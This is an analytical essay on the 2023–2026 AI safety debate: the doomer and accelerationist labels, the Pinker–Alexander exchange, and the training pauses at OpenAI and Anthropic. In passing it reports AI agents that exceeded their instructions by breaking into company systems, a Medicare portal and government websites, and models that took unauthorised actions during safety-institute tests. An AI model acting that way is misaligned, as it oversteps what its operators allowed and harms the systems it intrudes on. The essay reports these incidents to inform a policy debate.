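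By late 2026 many AI researchers seem to have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2024 only four in ten had opposed going as fast as possible, a much milder position. The surveys asked different questions and probably reached different people, so the exact size of the change is unknown, but the direction is fairly clear. The change would also put researchers close to the American public, most of whom already thought AI was moving too fast.

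The worry has also become more specific. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth, and the interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it. Less than a year later, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for the means to slow automated AI development. Some senior staff go much further. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within the next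 decade above 10%.

Better arguments probably don't explain most of this shift. The central arguments are older than ChatGPT, and short readings barely changed the views of Field's respondents. The evidence, however, has changed. Researchers have a harder time maintaining that "AGI is too far away" when their employer believes it may soon automate AI research, or that "we can always turn it off" after AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. Years of warnings may still have helped researchers to recognise what they were seeing, but the surveys can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the evidence.

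### Did the warnings build the companies?

Researchers who come to believe the warnings don't necessarily stop building AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the heads of two frontier developers. Amodei predicts a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Altman calls superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Some critics conclude that warnings backfire, because the people most persuaded by them decide to build the dangerous technology themselves.

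The history gives this some support. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was worried about extinction from AI well before most of the field. He and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, around a 2010 conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. In a May 2015 email released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their first large funding round was led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long paid for work on existential risk. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start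 OpenAI.

The email is better evidence than anything the company's founders said later, because it was private and written before the company existed. Still, Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and founders have reason to describe their companies as a response to danger rather than an attempt to get rich.

The usual reply is that someone else would have built these companies. Google set up its own deep-learning team in 2011 for ordinary commercial reasons, and its researchers invented the transformer while working on translation. Neural networks started to win competitions in 2012, and after that the money would have come with or without Yudkowsky. This argument is convincing about the field as a whole but less so about timing, since Google had the transformer for years and left it to OpenAI to bet on very large language models and release one to the public. The warnings probably brought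 frontier AI forward, perhaps by a year or two, though any figure is a guess.

The warnings also created most of the field that is supposed to use the extra time. Suppose that without them dangerous AI would arrive two years later, but with 60 alignment researchers instead of 600. In the final five years, 600 researchers do 3,000 years of work, while 60 researchers with seven years do 420. On those invented numbers, the warnings helped alignment research far more than they hurt it, although legislators would still have preferred the extra two years. The warnings look less beneficial if safety research itself speeds AI up. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings, which later made ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass audience.

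Altman's email expresses both fear and fatalism. The executive Borretti describes is similar: he decides to build superintelligence first because someone is bound to build it. Campaigners can therefore make a repeat less likely by explaining how governments could halt or slow development whenever they explain why it is dangerous. The two-camp framing can't have caused any of these companies to be founded, since they are all older than e/acc.

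Another warning is also less likely to backfire in this way now than in 2010, when hardly any investors had heard of AGI. By 2026 investors already knew that AI might be powerful. The remaining risk is that warnings draw talent to frontier developers. A worried graduate may join one to work on safety and end up improving its products, or may give the company a reputation for caution that helps it recruit everyone else. Asking new employees why they joined, and asking two years later what they were working on, would test this better than relying on founders' recollections.

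## How the labels are used in public debate

Amodei fears what AI could do but also runs a company that builds it, so labelling him either a doomer or an accelerationist ignores one of those facts. The news agency AFP counted him as a doomer in a guide to the camps that eNCA published in September 2026. AFP's other doomers were Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 open letter. Its accelerationists were mostly people who profit from AI, such as Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips.

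AFP used more than one test to assign the labels. It counts Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, as an accelerationist because he thinks warnings of extinction are overblown, which is a view about risk rather than speed. It puts OpenAI in the cautious middle but adds that the company is still accelerating. Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He and Amodei would both be doomers if AFP had gone by what people say about the danger, and accelerationists if it had gone by what their companies build.

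### Who gets called a doomer

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of training large models there and at OpenAI. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The announcement spread very widely. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more frequent just after the resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm or to political groups that the AI industry supports, though some had no known ties and a few were on the left.

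This is the closest thing to a count of how people use the label, but it is limited. Johnston chose the accounts because they took part in the backlash, so their tweets can't show how common "doomer" is in general. The timing doesn't show that the accounts coordinated either, because a thread with 173 million views would have drawn a burst of angry replies anyway. No published study appears to have counted how often newspapers use either label.

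Critics also apply the word "doomer" to very different targets, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether someone wants to close the AI companies or runs one. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, uses "AI Doomerism" for an authoritarian politics that she says has led to proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, directs the charge at the AI companies. After an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, Korman argued that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making an ordinary security problem worse. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise blames the industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity.

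Several critics fit neither label. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the claim that it will cause human extinction by 2030 and says that constant talk of extinction has made matters worse. He also defended Coxon against false claims about his career. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker is even harder to classify. In *Three Points on AI Safety* (2026), a post that Mechanize sponsored, he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years and opposes companies stopping on their own. But he wants the leading companies to keep enough of a lead that they can delay when something looks dangerous.

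Mechanize's founders make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They say that they want to engage with the people who accuse them of endangering the world, but that no standard argument or single text unites the AI safety community. Their complaint is also a good reason not to treat everyone in that community as holding one position.

Accelerationists often say that doomers are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that unaffiliated experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. This makes it very unlikely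 that the companies invented the fear, though they could still benefit from it, since a sincere warning can impress investors.

### A debate with three sides

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum proposed that the debate made more sense with three sides. "Boosters" mainly fear missing out on AI's benefits, "doomers" fear the end of the world, and "realists" fear what powerful people and companies will do with AI. On most questions, two of the three agree against the other:

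| Claim | Doomers | Boosters | Realists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk should be a major concern now | Yes | No | No |
| Too little regulation is more dangerous than too much | Yes | No | Yes |
| Something like AGI is likely within a few years | Yes | Yes | No |

A public debate that June had puzzled the contributor. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun described the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity any time soon and was more worried about disinformation and jobs. Although LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side, they would have opposed each other in a debate about regulation.

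For people who want delay, the table suggests that realists are allies on regulation and opponents on extinction. A campaigner who asks for independent safety tests can hope for support from two of the three groups, while one who asks for a pause to prevent extinction can count on only one. (Realists might support a pause for other reasons, such as limiting the power of a few companies.)

The proposal names only three of the eight possible combinations of answers to its three yes-or-no questions. It also has no separate category for the heads of frontier developers, as a commenter pointed out. Altman and Amodei have mostly sounded like doomers on all three questions, but they differ from Yudkowsky over how hard it is to make AI safe. The table leaves out views on that difficulty, which largely determine whether someone thinks building AI is defensible.

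### The "false binary" between ethics and safety

The 2023 open letter also started a quarrel among people who all wanted to restrain AI companies, because AI ethics researchers thought it neglected present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes of the two sides, which it calls Ethics and Alignment. The stereotypical Ethics researcher cares about present injustice, thinks its causes are social and dismisses most claims about AI's power as hype. The stereotypical Alignment researcher cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes those claims.

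The two groups came from different disciplines and in many cases had hardly worked together, so they often talked past each other. Bristow and his co-authors think the press and social media then exaggerated the conflict. They call the division a false binary because both groups think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, want strong regulation, and support many of the same policies. Members of each group also disagree with one another, for example about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use.

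The paper does identify one real difference. Alignment researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Many of their other disputes follow from this one, including how urgent the problem is and whether the other side is sincere. Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how many people fit either stereotype, so their claim that the conflict is overstated is plausible but untested.

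The lesson about common ground applies only partly to doomers and accelerationists. Ethics and Alignment researchers disagree mostly about which harms come first, and a government with enough staff can work on both kinds. Accelerationists want AI as soon as possible and doomers want it later, and a more civil debate won't resolve that disagreement.

The paper's point about "sorting" applies better here. When people's opinions line up into exclusive groups, conflict escalates more easily and fewer people with mixed views are left to explain each side to the other. Bristow and colleagues recommend being a "surprising validator", someone who openly agrees with the other side or criticises their own. Bayeslord did this by defending alignment research. A worried researcher would do the same by publicly admitting that a particular safety rule would achieve nothing.

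### How the framing can hurt

The two-camp framing lets an opponent answer a moderate proposal by attacking an extreme one. Soares and Yudkowsky would support measures as extreme as bombing data centres. A legislator who wants developers to report serious incidents has not proposed this, but if everyone who isn't an accelerationist is a doomer, an opponent can criticise her as though she had. Johnston thinks that much of the September backlash worked this way, by conflating support for government regulation of AI with extremism. One target was METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its measurements are as useful to an accelerationist who wants to know how fast AI is improving as they are to a doomer.

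The public doesn't seem to have been put off much, since a Quinnipiac poll published three weeks after Coxon resigned still found overwhelming support for independent safety standards. Legislators may be more sensitive because they have to defend their votes against well-funded opponents.

A label can also turn a view about AI into a sign of which side someone is on. During the backlash, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Most Republican voters think AI is developing too fast, and messages like this associate that view with the other side. Nobody has separated the effect of the labels on Republicans from the effect of having a Republican president who opposed slowing AI.

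Finally, the framing hides agreement between the camps. AFP's guide describes what each camp accuses the other of but names no measure that both would accept, although the founders of e/acc don't object to alignment research and many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction support safety tests. Overlooking this agreement hurts people who want delay less than it might seem, because testing and disclosure mostly don't slow development by themselves, but they can produce evidence that later persuades a government to slow it.

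### How the framing can help

Fights over AI draw attention to an issue that has ranked low among voters' priorities. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's salience rose more in one week in September than in the previous year. Coxon's resignation accounts for most of that rise, but the attacks on him probably helped keep the story in the news.

A choice between two camps may also favour delay. The largest group in Quinnipiac's poll wanted AI companies to slow down rather than stop. If the only options were stopping and going as fast as possible, many of these people would presumably pick stopping, since accelerationists have so few followers. Adding a cautious middle gives them a more comfortable option. In AFP's version the middle includes OpenAI, so readers could side with it without wanting the company to change anything. But if there are only two camps, people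 who dislike both may ignore the question.

Strong demands might also make weaker ones look reasonable, though an extreme group may instead discredit moderate ones. Sociologists call both outcomes radical flank effects. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate American civil rights groups had grown as other Black activists became more militant in the 1960s. Experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022 are better evidence of causation. About 2,800 people read about the animal rights or climate movement. They supported a moderate group more if the movement also had a radical group, because the moderate one seemed less radical by comparison.

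The details of those experiments make this less promising for AI. Radical tactics such as destroying property produced the effect, but radical aims did not. Yudkowsky and Soares have radical aims but pursue them by writing books and giving talks, so their demand for a worldwide halt may do little to make an audit look mild. The effect also depends on people telling the moderates from the radicals. Participants read about two distinct groups, whereas calling everyone a doomer hides the difference. A campaigner who hopes to benefit from a radical flank therefore has reason to want the public to know that there are several positions.

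Accelerationists can also have a radical flank. A company that releases a more powerful model every few months looks restrained next to people who would welcome machines replacing humanity.

### Pinker and Alexander

A long exchange in the autumn of 2026 raised the question of whether people can still argue once these labels are in use. On 20 September, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had spent long enough calling worried people "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy and reward clever insults, much the same objections that are made to the two-camp framing. He still considered most doomer scenarios "preposterous", but said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person.

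Pinker hadn't always separated the arguments from the people who make them. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he criticized people who worry about existential risk for sharing bad reasoning habits, as well as members, with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Duncan goes much further and judges the warnings of 2026 by that community's history of abusive experiments and race science. That history is relevant when someone asks to be trusted, but it isn't evidence about whether an argument anyone can check is sound, or about what an AI agent did to a company's servers.

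Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He wrote that he had wanted one because duels are illegal and he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He then addressed Pinker's arguments in turn, starting with the claim that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until it amounts to omniscience. Pinker's view was that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing it.

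Alexander answers without relying on a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of human ability. In 2022, critics of AI had noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. They did, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Alexander adds that the models best at translation also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so abilities seem to rise together.

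This is a convincing reply to the claim that AI would stop improving, but it doesn't show that a much more capable AI would kill people. Pinker could be wrong about whether AI would keep improving and still be right about extinction.

Pinker (2026) answered on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay in which he promised to explain the difference between AI safety and AI doom. He began with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and noted that Alexander has put the probability of extinction at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in the novelist's voice, quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

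According to Robbins, Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They agree a little less than this suggests. In the same account, Alexander wants limits on computing power and thinks the alternative to successful alignment research is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for harm, which would still let them build superintelligence if they could afford the damages.

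Despite the labels, each man quoted the other and replied at length. But the labels probably obscured the argument for everyone else. Pinker's second essay takes most of an hour to read, and Robbins thinks the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man".

Separating safety from doom is useful because it lets people who doubt extinction support safety measures without joining a movement they dislike. Bristow and colleagues similarly recommend distinguishing the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. But Pinker's distinction also puts Alexander on the "doom" side because of his estimate of the risk, even though Alexander has opposed asking companies to stop on their own. Such an estimate is a poor guide to what a person wants done about the risk. The separation also has a drawback for people who want delay, since "safety" without any fear of catastrophe gives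 a government little reason to spend years on it.

### Right about the direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits the more extreme view into three predictions: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly after arriving. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics, among whom he counts Pinker, but thinks their best arguments are only about speed and scale. In his view, AI may improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, and become powerful more unevenly, but it would still be heading in the direction they predict.

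Williams also thinks the sceptics' forecasting record should make them less confident. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

Sceptics who accept that the fast view might be right may have a reason to support some delay. Suppose a sceptic gives the fast view a 15% chance of being true, and puts the risk of extinction at 30% if it is. The risk from this scenario is then 4.5%. If a year of delay removed a quarter of it, the risk would fall by about 1.1 percentage points, which is more than the 0.75 points that Carlsmith's calculation requires for people alive today. The sceptic can reach this conclusion without becoming a doomer in any ordinary sense. A sceptic who gave the fast view only a 5% chance would not reach it.

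### Trump's change of tone

President Trump used accelerationist language in September and some of the doomers' language in November. On 14 September he called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". By early November, Reuters was quoting him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, he said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details.

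The change is easy to overstate. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A guardrail in this sense could be a test or a hotline, and his condition about China rules out most measures that would slow American companies much. Still, Trump negotiated over the danger two months after dismissing it as a hoax, which would normally be awkward for a politician, and he conceded nothing to the people he had mocked. A government can apparently ridicule doomers in public without committing itself to the accelerationists' policy.

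### Do both camps assume superintelligence is inevitable?

Some critics reject the debate because they think both sides make the same mistake. James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema in December 2025 that doomers and accelerationists both assume superintelligence is inevitable. Müller and Spielkamp make a similar case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say that optimists, who expect AGI to solve problems such as climate change, and pessimists, who expect it to threaten extinction, both treat speculation about the future as a fixed assumption. In their view, this leads people to debate how to align superintelligence when they should be asking what kinds of AI they want and who should control them.

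The criticism is fair to accelerationists who call the technology unstoppable, and to developers who say that someone will build it anyway. It is much less fair to people who want to stop it. Müller and Spielkamp cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time as an example of pessimistic determinism, but its title includes the words "We Need to Shut it All Down", which implies that he thinks people can stop the technology. Yudkowsky does share Andreessen's belief that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, but these are claims about engineering that evidence can support or undermine.

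Müller and Spielkamp also object that people who worry about extinction multiply a tiny probability by a nearly infinite number of future lives, so that no present harm can outweigh it. Some philosophers do argue this way, but the case for slowing AI doesn't depend on it, as Carlsmith's calculation for people now alive shows. Researchers who put the risk at 5% or 10% also aren't relying on tiny probabilities.

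The two-camp framing makes their complaint more accurate. When a debate includes only people who expect superintelligence soon, the audience hears no disagreement about whether it is coming. A newspaper could fix this by including Mitchell, or by asking the doomer how a government would prevent superintelligence.

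## Whether advocacy slowed AI developers between 2023 and 2026

The people who signed the open letter of March 2023 wanted every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training runs for safety reasons. It is hard to tell whether campaigners deserve any credit for that, because by then both companies had plenty of other reasons to delay.

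### Two appeals in 2023

In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. He was correcting an early draft of the letter, which had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, rather than announcing a change of plans in response to it. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July. Nobody has identified a training run that the letter delayed. A gap between training runs is poor evidence of restraint unless one knows what the company had planned.

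Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May 2023. It was easy to sign because it called for reducing the risk of extinction without asking anyone to delay anything. Any effect it had was probably through governments. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test frontier models, although it had already announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, before the statement came out. In August 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. A Chinese news report, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), lists this among the events that led up to OpenAI's first training pause. If the warnings of 2023 helped create the institute, they may have contributed a little to that pause.

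### What the companies' staff asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development down, or halt it for a while, if that became necessary. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company planned to spend the next few months working out with governments and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Some sceptics saw this as business strategy. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), observed that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company whose billions of dollars in revenue would keep coming in.

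On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) names several senior signatories, including Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, which committed them to very little.

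Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. According to Liu, OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, then resumed part of it but kept its largest planned run on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

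The staff letter probably didn't cause the pause, which went further than the signatories had asked for. OpenAI attributed the pause to recent security incidents and to signs that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the letter, so at least one senior person there already thought developers might need to slow down.

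Outsiders had trouble judging OpenAI's motives. Liu quotes online commenters who asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had fixed the problems, and one who suspected that AI companies would start using "safety pauses" to explain disappointing training runs. OpenAI's investors were unhappy at the time because its quarterly revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Pressure from investors could have given OpenAI a motive to make excuses, but it also gave the company a reason to hurry.

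### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from his company. He argued that extra time had become much more useful than in 2023 and proposed three steps that companies and governments could take in any order.

The first step is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier developer, with about as much access as employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers this step essential because without it nobody could verify a promise to slow down.

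The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

The third is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He wants the United States to work with China on safety but keep its controls on chip exports.

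| Step | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has started working with them, and a White House accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry |
| Coordination among democracies | Several company heads endorsed the idea, but they have announced no common limit |
| Global coordination | The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, with no limit on the pace of development |

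The most advanced of the three steps is therefore the one that doesn't slow anything by itself, though it can reveal whether a company is slowing down. Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. METR published this less than two months after Amodei called for slower progress, although much of the data presumably predated his essay.

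### Support, opposition and suspicion

Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk both backed Amodei on the day the essay came out. Gupta (2026) quotes Altman in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* as saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for several weeks, which suggests that Amodei did not have to persuade him. Parekh (2026) lists Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* among those who agreed within hours.

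Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, but a chip maker benefits when developers do more training. The White House was also hostile. Within two days of the essay, Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But the administration later produced the accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, so its first reaction did not reliably predict what it would accept.

The endorsements committed the company heads to little, as none of them had to slow down unless the others did. OpenAI went further and stopped training its most advanced models in the week of 21 September. On the 28th it said it was also delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and hadn't quite met the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised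 behaviour. The training pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites. In October the company resumed reinforcement learning, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier models in training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Critics attacked Amodei's plan as self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that an industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. An equal limit on everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and that bank supervisors are effective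 only because governments can punish banks.

The point about punishment was good, and Amodei partly met it in November by proposing that governments be able to block both the release and the training of models that present an unacceptable risk. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. People who own no shares in AI companies had been asking for the same things for years. The initial public offering went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most on record.

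### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers and said that Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect the finished model from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and said that no security incident had prompted it.

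Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some, but far from all, of the six weeks.

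He still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait absurdly short. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days but won't adopt that unilaterally. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that nobody can stop, and that all progress ceases during each wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14, or 84 days. This is generous to Anthropic, since Lifland estimated a delay of only two to four weeks for the same policy after allowing for other research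 to continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposed laws but objects to Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example that rivals feel pressure to follow. To set that example as a leading developer, Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence, and Mowshowitz considers even its best safety standards woefully inadequate.

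A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic with a calculation. Suppose AI goes well with 80% probability if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does. Stopping alone then lowers the probability by 20 points unless others follow. If a general slowdown would raise the probability to 95%, stopping alone is better whenever it has more than a 57% chance of producing one (20 points lost, divided by the 35 gained if others follow). Few people would put the chance that high for Anthropic's rivals and China together, so the defence holds on these numbers. However, it only justifies not stopping altogether, and doesn't explain why the wait has to be 14 days rather than 30.

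Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That possibility offers some protection, but outsiders would learn more if the embedded evaluators published how Anthropic had planned to use its chips in December and how it did use them.

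Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage. The rise doesn't show that they welcomed it, because the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before and may have been recovering.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

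To define the limit, they suggested a measure from Pachocki called perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a rule might forbid training a model below a certain perplexity until its developer had shown that the safeguards were ready.

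Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable, was easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the perplexity limit could keep increasing capabilities that way. OpenAI had just had to pause this kind of training, which a perplexity limit would not have restricted.

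Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan believes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. A cap on the computing power used for any one training run could therefore miss much of the progress. Lifland prefers to cap the total computing power that companies use for AI research. Kaplan's findings are less of a problem for that idea, because he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for such research in his essay.

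In 2023 neither company had agreed even to a six-month pause. Both now accept in principle that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before going past certain levels of capability. But they disagree about how to measure those levels and have not jointly set any, so the exchange has not yet delayed anything.

### Events, money and advocacy

Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident. He did not credit campaigners, and he still thought their 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. OpenAI likewise cited incidents and what its models could do.

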